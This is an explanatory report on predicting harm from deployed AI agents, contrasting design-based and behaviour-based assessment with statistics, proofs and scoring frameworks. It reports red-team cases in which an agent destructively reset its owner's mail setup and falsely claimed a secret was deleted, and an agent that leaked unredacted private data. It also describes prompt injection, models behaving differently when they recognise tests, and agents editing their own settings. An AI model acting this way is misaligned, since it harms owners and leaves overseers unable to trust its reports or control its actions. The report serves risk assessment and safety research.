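# Predicting harm from deployed AI systems: design features and observed behaviour

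## Two ways of judging what an AI system might do

Before a company releases an AI system, or a bank or hospital starts using one, somebody usually has to judge what harm it might do. A **design-based assessment** judges risk without running the system, using its code, its tools and permissions, the human oversight over it, and the documents that describe it. A **behaviour-based assessment** judges risk from what people see the system do in tests, simulations or ordinary use. Most assessments mix the two, but it helps to distinguish them because they go wrong in different ways.

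Both approaches have precedents in engineering. Design-based assessment descends from hazard analysis, in which engineers study a system's design to work out how it could fail. In the early 1960s engineers at Bell Laboratories developed one such method, the fault tree, for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. They started from a possible accident and worked backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A later method, systems-theoretic process analysis, examines interactions among components, people and surroundings as well as broken parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that researchers now apply to AI.

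Behaviour-based assessment comes from software testing, in which a programmer runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove there are none. AI testers also adopted the security practice of using a "red team", a group of people who play the attacker and look for weaknesses.

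### An email assistant

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that can read its owner's mailbox, open web pages and send messages. The owner asks it to find a plumber for Thursday. The assistant searches old emails, looks up opening hours on the plumber's website and writes to ask for an appointment.

The assistant is an **agent**, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, which are pieces of software that let it act on its surroundings. This assistant has three tools. It is built around a **model**, a trained program that takes in text and produces more text but cannot open a mailbox on its own. The **system** is the model together with everything developers have built around it, including the tools, the screen where the owner types and the code, called scaffolding, that turns the model's output into actions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which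 is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. If the company removes the tool for sending messages, the model stays the same, but the system can do much less damage.

### What the design tells an assessor

An assessor who has only the assistant's code and settings can already fill in a table like this one.

| Tool | What it reaches | Who approves its use | Can the owner undo it? |
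|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Every message, including bank letters and password resets | Nobody | Nothing changes in the mailbox |
| Open web pages | The public web, including pages that strangers wrote | Nobody | Usually nothing to undo |
| Send messages | Anyone with an email address | The owner or nobody, depending on a setting | No |

The first two columns describe the assistant's **access**: the data, tools, credentials (passwords and keys) and networks it can reach. Access is wider than authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can edit a shared calendar, which does not by itself give it authority to cancel another person's meeting. The table also shows that the assistant reads text from strangers and can send private text out, a combination that worries security researchers. A stranger could therefore attempt a **prompt injection**,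 which is text placed in material the model reads and which the model then obeys as if it came from its user.

The third column concerns **autonomy**, or how far the system acts without a person approving or correcting each step. Autonomy is easy to confuse with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a system can have much of one and little of the other, because developers choose how much to involve the user. They describe five roles for the user, ranging from an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, to an observer, who watches while the agent makes all the decisions. A highly capable email assistant that must ask before sending each message therefore has much less autonomy than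 a program that can only do sums but runs all day with nobody watching.

An assessment should record separately whether each action can be undone. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action was permitted, whether it matched what they had asked for, whether they could reverse it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* accordingly recommends that documentation treat read-only inspection, reversible edits, outside communication and hard-to-reverse changes as separate classes, each with its own permission, checkpoint and recovery method. A single autonomy rating for the whole assistant would not distinguish sorting newsletters from writing to the owner's employer.

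All of this depends on the table being accurate. The **specification** is the written account of what a system can access and do, and it may differ from the system as configured. If the manual describes an approval step that an administrator has since switched off, an assessor who reads only the manual will wrongly assume that the step is still in place.

### What a week of testing tells

Now suppose the company gives a team of testers one week. They fill a mailbox with invented letters, fix the version of the model, its instructions and its tools, run the same tasks many times and record every step. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out the sequence such work should follow. It starts with questions about what could go wrong, how badly and how likely that is. These questions are turned into requirements that testers can check, and the sequence ends in a decision. For the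 assistant, a worry about leaked bank details might become the requirement that it never forward an account number to an unknown address. The testers count how often it breaks this requirement, and the company then releases the product, reduces its autonomy or sends it back for repair.

Testers can measure a model's **capability**, which is what it can do when it tries, and its **propensity**, which is what it tends to do when given the chance. An assistant may be able to spot a fraudulent invoice and still tend to pay it before reporting the problem. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that comparing a task's demands with a model's capabilities is not enough to predict behaviour, especially for agents that deal with other agents and people.

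Propensity also needs a different kind of measurement. In the simplest standard model of capability, the chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, so more ability always helps. With a propensity such as risk aversion, a system can have too much or too little. An over-cautious assistant asks its owner about every newsletter, while a reckless one guesses at an answer to the solicitor's letter. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the standard curves to cover propensities, with the ordinary capability model as a special case. Romero and colleagues built test items for 28 propensities on this basis. Each item has a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and a system should answer correctly if its propensity lies between them. The items are still imprecise. A language model that rated 8,374 of them without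 seeing the intended bounds recovered both bounds exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level on both in 83.2%.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this sort on agents similar to the email assistant. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own mailboxes and ran on models from early 2026. One agent refused when a researcher asked it for the social security number in an email. When asked to forward the whole email instead, it sent the number, bank account and medical details unredacted. That weakness would be hard to find in a list of permissions, since both requests used the same access.

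In another case, a researcher pressed an agent that belonged to someone else to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its entire local mail setup and announced that the secret was gone. The owner lost the use of the agent's mail and then found the email still on the provider's server. A careful reader of the design could have noticed that the agent lacked a deletion tool and could run any command on its machine, but few would have predicted the reset. The case also shows that testers have to check the mailbox itself and not just the agent's report.

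Another reason to doubt test results is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition **evaluation awareness**, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common.

### Where reading ends and running begins

Some methods seem to fit either category, so this report sorts them by whether their evidence comes from the system in operation.

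Reading code is a design-based method, even when it is highly technical. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, without running them. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. An assessor can check this setting in a minute without putting anyone at risk. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection cannot capture behaviour that emerges only in a complex environment, or the adjustments an agent makes in response to its user.

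Running a simulation is a behaviour-based method, even if every email in the mailbox is fake and no message reaches a real recipient, because the model's responses are real. A single document can contain both kinds of evidence. A developer's published account of a system may list its permissions, which is design evidence, and also report test results, which are second-hand evidence of behaviour.

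Monitoring after release is also behaviour-based, and in one respect it is the best evidence, because it covers real owners with real mailboxes. However, it comes too late to forecast the behaviour of the release being monitored. The company can use this year's records to predict the behaviour of next year's version, but only if it assumes that the new model, tools and customers resemble the old ones.

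### What a forecast can claim

Assessors often write that a system "poses a risk", which can mean several things. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A forecast that estimates the probability of harm needs more evidence than one that only identifies a hazard.

The easiest claim to establish is that a harm is **possible**. The email assistant can leak a bank letter because it can read one and can send mail. A single leak in testing would also show this. Shapira and colleagues base their method on the principle that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and they did not try to estimate how often their agents failed. It is much harder to establish that a harm is **impossible**. Tests cannot do so, and Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team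 which finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low. Examining the design can sometimes establish it, provided that the assessor has found every route to the harm. For example, removing the assistant's send tool can still leave a route for leaks, because a web address can itself carry text to whoever runs the site.

A harder claim is that **one system is riskier than another**. An assessor might say that an assistant which sends messages unasked is more dangerous than a version which waits for approval. This comparison doesn't require a risk estimate for either system, and it may be all a buyer choosing between them needs. But the ranking is reliable only if the products are otherwise alike and people use the approval step as its designers hoped. An owner who has clicked "approve" two hundred times this week may have stopped reading the messages. If one product has the approval step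 and the other has narrower access, the assessor must also decide how much weight to give each feature.

The hardest claim to support is that a harm will occur **at a given rate**, such as one misdirected message in every 10,000 sent. To support it, the assessor needs to know the **exposure**, the amount of use over which harms are counted, in units such as messages, conversations, miles or patients. Five **incidents** (recorded events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) in a year would be alarming for an assistant with fifty owners but remarkably few for one with fifty million. The rate also depends on what owners ask the assistant to do and how many strangers try to trick it, neither of which appears in the code.

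### Hits, misses and hindsight

Testing whether a forecasting method works requires comparing its forecasts with what happened. A yes-or-no forecast has four possible outcomes. If an assessor predicts that an assistant will leak mail within a year and it does, the forecast is a **hit**; if it does not, the forecast is a **false alarm**. If the assessor predicts no leak and one occurs, the forecast is a **miss**; if none occurs, it is a **correct all-clear**.

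Weather forecasters learned long ago that a single score can be badly misleading. In 1884 the American meteorologist J. P. Finley published the following results from an experiment in tornado forecasting:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct all-clears |

Finley claimed that his forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur were right more than 95% of the time, and critics attacked the measure within six months, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. His arithmetic was correct, since 2,708 of the 2,803 forecasts (96.6%) came true. But a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives more informative scores. Finley foresaw slightly more than half of the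 tornadoes, and 72% of his predictions that a tornado would occur were false alarms. Serious harm from an AI system is also rare relative to how much the system is used, so an assessor who declares everything safe will nearly always be right but will help nobody.

Often one of the four boxes cannot be filled in. Glahn (2005) pointed out that the number of correct all-clears is unknown for American tornado warnings. The gap is wider for AI, because a method's false alarms may go uncounted too. Catalogues of incidents record harms, but few people keep a list of assistants that were judged dangerous and then ran for years without trouble.

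For this reason, a forecast written down beforehand deserves more weight than one reconstructed after the event. Part of the case is psychological. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff reported experiments in which people who knew how an episode had ended came to see that ending as relatively inevitable. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary from a US health agency, uses Fischhoff's name for this tendency, "creeping determinism". The finding is well known, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one success, with 890 participants, and two failures.

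The other part comes from which cases get counted, and it would remain even without hindsight bias. Every assistant that can send mail has a send tool, including all those that never leaked anything. An analyst who starts from a leak and looks back through the design will find the send tool and may conclude that it predicted the leak. Because the analyst starts from known harms, they can find hits and perhaps misses, but never false alarms. A forecast made in advance can turn out to be either a miss or a false alarm, provided that it names the version of the system, the harm and the period, and that someone later checks the assistants that caused no trouble.

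## What designs and tests can show in principle

Suppose the testers run the email assistant on 10,000 tasks and see no leak. The true leak rate may be zero, or it may be too low to show up in 10,000 tasks. The highest plausible rate can be calculated with elementary probability.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Let p be the chance that the assistant leaks something in a single task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers reject any rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest rate they cannot reject satisfies

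(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the **rule of three**: if n independent, representative trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the assistant, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If customers use it 10 million times, 3,000 leaks would still be compatible with a test that found none.

That figure is an upper bound, and the real number may be zero. An assessor who started by treating every rate as equally likely would expect about 1,000 leaks. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on events that have not yet happened, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that 95% bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend stating openly what one already knew and using the whole range of plausible rates.

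Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* was a reminder to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations that a complication absent from the series can still happen. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety applies 3/n to side effects that never appeared in trials, even though this can make some of them look more common than they are.

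*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test models. AdvBench, a widely cited set, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers produces none in a test.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
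|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

So a clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur also calculates how much the result should change the view of an assessor who is undecided between two rates. If the assessor initially considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, 520 clean answers reduce the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability falls only to about 44%.

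Testing usually reveals some failures. Developers fix them and carry on, but they worry about types of failure they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The paper's algorithm keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next test session will contain a new type of failure. Testers may check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough. Repeated checking would invalidate the guarantee of an ordinary 95% bound, because with enough checks the bound will eventually be too low by chance. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than the standard estimator. In its basic form, it assumes that each test task is an independent draw from the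 tasks the system will meet after release.

### Software that must almost never fail

In the early 1990s, engineers argued about how much testing could show about the safety of aircraft software. Aviation rules set a limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to check this by testing. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy would have to run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before engineers could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

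Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after such a test must be basing most of that confidence on something other than the test.

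Fixing the faults that testing reveals helps less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

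Faster computers have eased part of this problem. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing, but noted that the uncertainty is then about the simulator and whatever decides if each answer was right. An AI company can likewise run a million simulated mailboxes overnight, but a person or another model has to judge the results. If that judge notices only half of the leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate after a run with no detected leaks doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

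### Where AI systems break the assumptions

The rule of three holds only if trials are independent, inputs are representative, the system does not change, and nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Flight software only partly meets some of these conditions, and an email assistant that reads strangers' messages may meet none of them.

*Independence.* Test writers usually produce prompts in families by rewording a template, and a model that handles one prompt well will probably handle the rest of its family well too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ measures how alike the results within it are. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the assistant's 10,000 clean tasks count as only about 2,900 independent ones, and the ceiling of 3,000 leaks rises to roughly 10,000. Kaur cautions that this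 is an approximation. Few developers publish enough for readers to make even this correction. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328 for its Claude 2 model but had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers could not work out the rate per response, which is what a user experiences.

*Representative inputs.* Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble what attackers send. But a clean result on one population of inputs does not limit the failure rate in another, unless the assessor has some reason to link them. All the failures could lie among inputs that are very rare in the test and common in use.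 Evaluation awareness makes this worse, since a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use.

*An unchanging system.* Butler and Finelli assume in their calculation that the chance of failure is constant, and they remark that a system whose failure rate varied would need still more testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time. A vendor that retrains the assistant's model to fix one fault may also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero after retraining. In practice assessors carry over some confidence from the old version, but they cannot use the rule of three to work out how much to carry over.

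Using random tests to predict how often an assistant will leak assumes that no one is trying to make it leak. Suppose one input in a million causes a leak. A random test of 10,000 inputs will miss it 99% of the time, but an attacker who discovers that input can send it every day, so the leak rate in use depends on the attacker's effort. Having people attack the system tests for this better than random prompts do, but an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

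One such trial can be very informative. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts would be in distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often gives no information when it fails. Testers can find out whether a campaign is informative only by trying it on a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the results of this check.

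These difficulties also affect more elaborate statistics. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task. It warns that these bounds hold only under assumptions that audits do not check, both about the model and about the shift from testing to deployment.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

A company may also want to know what an agent will choose to do in a setting where it has never worked. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) calculates how much an observer can infer about this from the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

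They make assumptions that favour the tester. They assume that the agent behaves as if it consulted a **world model**, an internal account of what causes what, and chose whatever that model predicts will score best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed it. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has unlimited data, but cannot see the world model.

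Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients well as possible. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. The AI must now treat people who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first as things stand and then under two world models the AI might have.

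| Patient type | Normal blood pressure | What works now | With pressure set to 1: first world model | With pressure set to 1: second world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| **Success rate** | | **A 40%, B 60%** | **A 20%, B 80%** | **A 80%, B 40%** |

Both world models fit everything anyone has observed. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose pressure was already 1, but nobody has seen the other three types at that pressure. More data from the old clinic would not help tell the models apart. An AI with the first model will prescribe B to the new patients, and an AI with the second will prescribe A.

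Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can exclude a decision. In a simple case like this one, the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose A if

P(pressure 1 and well, given B) + P(pressure 1 and not well, given A) > 1.

The sum for excluding A is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the sum for excluding B is 0.2, so both stay possible. The observer can conclude only that the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A in success rate lies between −0.4 and +0.8. Without any data, it could lie anywhere from −1 to +1. Neither term in the sum can exceed 40%, the share of old patients who had a pressure of 1. In this simple setting, the observer can therefore exclude A or B only if the new circumstance made up more than half of the old cases.

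The range narrows if the observer watches the agent in several environments or knows something about the causal structure of the problem. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, the data don't rule out any decision. The range also widens if the agent is pursuing something that only correlates with the goal people gave it. With a correlation of 90%, as the paper defines it, the lower limit on B's estimated advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

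How far these results apply depends on whether real agents have world models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives one reason to think capable agents do. A thermostat controls temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same, but an agent that kept succeeding however people rewired its surroundings would need to keep track of what causes what. The introduction presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, showing that an observer can recover the causal model of an agent that adapts perfectly to such changes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see their whole environment. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent across the relevant goals, an observer can reconstruct a world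 model that explains its behaviour but is still wrong.

These theorems don't conflict with the medical example, because they apply only when the observer has seen the agent succeed under many different interventions. A week of tests in one invented mailbox covers far fewer. If an agent has no consistent world model, the observer cannot rely on even the wide ranges that Bellot and colleagues derive.

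### What a closed path rules out

Design-based assessment can sometimes avoid the problem of sampling. If no tool, network connection or shared file allows text to leave the assistant's machine, the assistant cannot leak a letter, whatever its model does. This holds for every input, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

An open path does not show how often harm will occur. Two assistants may have the same permissions, yet one forwards bank letters to anyone who asks and the other almost always refuses. Assessors have to measure the rate from behaviour, or extrapolate when it is too low to observe.

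A closed path is only as good as the evidence that it is closed. Let H be the harm, and let S be the statement "the specification is true and its boundary holds". By the rules of probability,

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | not S) × P(not S).

If S excludes the harm, then P(H | S) is zero and the first term disappears. Since P(H | not S) cannot be more than 1,

**P(H) ≤ P(not S).**

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same equation to examine scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, with S standing for "the argument is sound". They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly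 all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

### A perfect proof and a 1% mistake

Suppose the assistant's vendor has proved mathematically that the product, set up as specified, cannot send mail outside the customer's company. In 1% of installations, an administrator leaves outside mail switched on. For a customer picked at random, P(not S) is then at least 0.01. If nothing else can go wrong, the vendor can promise only that the chance of a leak in a given year is at most 1%, and a better proof would not lower that limit. If one in ten misconfigured installations leaks something during the year, the actual chance is 0.1%.

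The 1% figure is invented, but people do make mistakes at such rates even when the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues put the rate of dosing errors in hospitals at about 1–2%.

It also matters whether the mistakes are independent. If each administrator controls their own setting, about ten customers will be exposed, with 100,000 uses a year between them. If the vendor controls one setting for everybody and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, probably no uses will be exposed, but a mistake would expose all 10 million. The average number of exposed uses is the same in both cases. A clean record from the first 500 customers would be reassuring about a leak path if the settings are separate, but if all customers share one, it might mean only that nobody had yet triggered the fault.

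Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the real product may differ from that description. In their 2011 retrospective, they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, assessors have to estimate P(not S) by judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain necessary, because much of the uncertainty about a safety claim comes from lack of knowledge.

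The vendor could, however, measure some of P(not S) by having every installation try to send a message to an outside address and report whether the message got through. If the vendor can only inspect a sample, the rule of three applies again. Finding no misconfiguration in 300 randomly chosen installations gives an upper bound of 1% on the misconfiguration rate, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 installations.

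Adding a second barrier can help too. If the permission setting and a separate network filter each independently fail 1% of the time, both fail in only 1 case in 10,000. If one administrator configured both from the same mistaken instructions, they could fail together as often as 1% of the time. Even software written separately may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

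### Whether a more capable model weakens the boundary

Whether an administrator makes a mistake does not depend on how capable the model is. But a more capable model may be better at using the open path, which would raise P(H | not S). The inequality would still hold, but the actual risk would be closer to the 1% ceiling.

P(not S) itself can rise when the boundary has a flaw that its designers missed. A stronger model may find the flaw while looking for another way to finish a task, even if a weaker model never did. Suppose that 2% of correctly configured installations contain such a flaw, and that the old model would break through 1% of these and the new model half. With the 1% misconfiguration rate included, switching to the new model raises P(not S) from about 1% to about 2%, even though nobody has changed a permission. An agent could also make the specification false by editing its own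 settings or persuading an administrator to change them.

A stronger model need not always raise P(not S). The vendor might use it to find configuration flaws before release, which would lower P(not S). If the system has no connection to the outside at all, greater skill may not help the model get past its boundaries. Recorded failures of isolation are the most direct evidence of how often models actually do so. An assessor who estimated P(not S) with last year's model should estimate it again when the vendor installs a new one, even if the table of permissions is identical.

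## Scoring risk from code, permissions and documents

A company can study the permissions of one email assistant by hand, but a bank with two hundred agents or a regulator watching a whole market needs a quicker method. Researchers have proposed several scores that an assessor can work out from a system's code or documents. An assessor can treat such a score as a measure of risk only if different raters give the same system roughly the same score and systems with higher scores go on to cause more harm. Both conditions need checking, because raters can agree on a score that does not predict harm.

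Researchers often report agreement between raters as **kappa**, which allows for agreement by luck. If Pₒ is the share of comparisons in which raters agree, and Pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. By convention, anything above about 0.6 counts as substantial.

### Reading autonomy from code

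Cihon and colleagues score AutoGen applications on five attributes without running them. Actions and environment make up "impact", or how much the system could affect. Orchestration (how agents take turns), human involvement and observability make up "oversight". Three researchers scored ten applications, then reached a consensus. The table gives the three levels of each attribute, the number of applications at each level and how closely the raters agreed.

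| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications (lower, middle, higher) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for particular actions | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host machine | Internet and host machine both open | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
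| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a cap on turns | No cap | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Consults the user at every step | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

To score an application, a rater searches its orchestration code (its scaffolding) for particular settings. The application gets the highest score on actions if the developer has not switched off code execution, and on orchestration if the developer has not capped the number of turns. For environment, the rater checks whether code runs inside a container, a walled-off part of the machine. The framework's defaults matter because a missing line can be enough for the highest score. Most developers in the sample kept AutoGen's defaults, but Composio, a platform for building agents,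 consistently overrode one of them to run code outside the container.

Five of the ten applications, including Composio, received the highest scores for actions, environment and human involvement. They could run any code on an open machine without consulting anyone. However, the score for human involvement is only a rough guide, because in some AutoGen systems one agent talks to the user while many others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools has more autonomy than one that needs it after every mouse click.

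Overall kappa was 0.64. The low figure for actions is worrying, because actions determine which harms are possible. AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do, since developers can write their own tools or add a second framework. But the figure is also low partly because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, which was high because eight of the ten applications ended up in the same category. If the individual ratings were spread like the consensus ones, the raters agreed in about 78% of comparisons on actions and 80% on orchestration, even though the kappas were very different. Ten applications with so little variety can't show whether raters would distinguish a dangerous set of actions from a mild one.

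Suppose the vendor built the email assistant on AutoGen, switched off code execution, ran it in a container with web access and capped it at thirty turns. The assistant scores "middle" for actions, environment and orchestration. If it must ask before sending email but can read and browse freely, its human involvement is mixed, which also scores "middle". If it can send without asking, that score rises to "higher". If the owner has an activity page, the assistant scores "lower" for observability.

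An assistant that sorted newsletters in an otherwise empty mailbox could get the same scores. The container protects the vendor's machine, but the bank letters reach the model through a tool the vendor meant it to have. The five separate scores also leave out the combination of private data, strangers' text and a way to send messages out, which security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". Cihon and colleagues did not check their scores against later harm, and they left comparing the scores with the behaviour of running agents to future work.

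### Who decides, and what the system can do

Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, based on what the user has to do. The table applies them to the task of finding a plumber, with the same model and tools at every level.

| Level and user's role | How the assistant handles the plumber |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The owner runs the search, and the assistant suggests search terms or wording |
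| 2. Collaborator | They divide the work, and the owner can edit or take over any part of it |
| 3. Consultant | The assistant makes the plan and asks about price and timing; the owner can comment or pause it |
| 4. Approver | The assistant picks a plumber and writes the message, stopping only for a password or a sign-off |
| 5. Observer | The assistant books the plumber; the owner can read the log or press an emergency off switch |

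Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one environment, so giving the agent a new tool would require renewing the certificate.

The proposed "assisted evaluation" would determine an agent's level of autonomy from its behaviour rather than by inspecting its code. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails to reach a target success rate, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more help, until it does. The level depends on how much help the agent needed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. The procedure as described would give the same level to an agent that needed help because its developers made it ask and to one that needed help because it could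 not do the work.

A level can also overstate the safety that a human role provides. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that needs approval to do so. If approval takes only one click, the two agents carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues propose the levels and the evaluation but do not measure whether raters agree or whether agents at higher levels later do more harm.

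A framework from Singapore starts from what the system can do. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework. What they call capabilities are kinds of action that a system can carry out with its tools, such as running code or making payments, and not the skill of the model. An assessor using ARC works through these steps:

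1. List the system's components (model, tools, instructions and memory), its design (how agents connect, who may do what, and what monitoring exists) and its kinds of action.
2. Look up the risks attached to each in a register. Every entry names a source, a way of failing and a resulting hazard.
3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, given how the organisation will use the system.
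4. Keep the risks that reach the organisation's thresholds, apply the controls listed for them, and judge whether what remains is acceptable.

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. The first, a research assistant that searches the web, has 38 applicable risks. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, since attackers need no access to the system and real cases exist. After applying thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 risks remain, and they require 17 controls. The second system, which builds and deploys simple web apps, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain. Some of the difference in remaining risks comes from the second system's hypothetical owner being more cautious and setting the likelihood threshold at 3.

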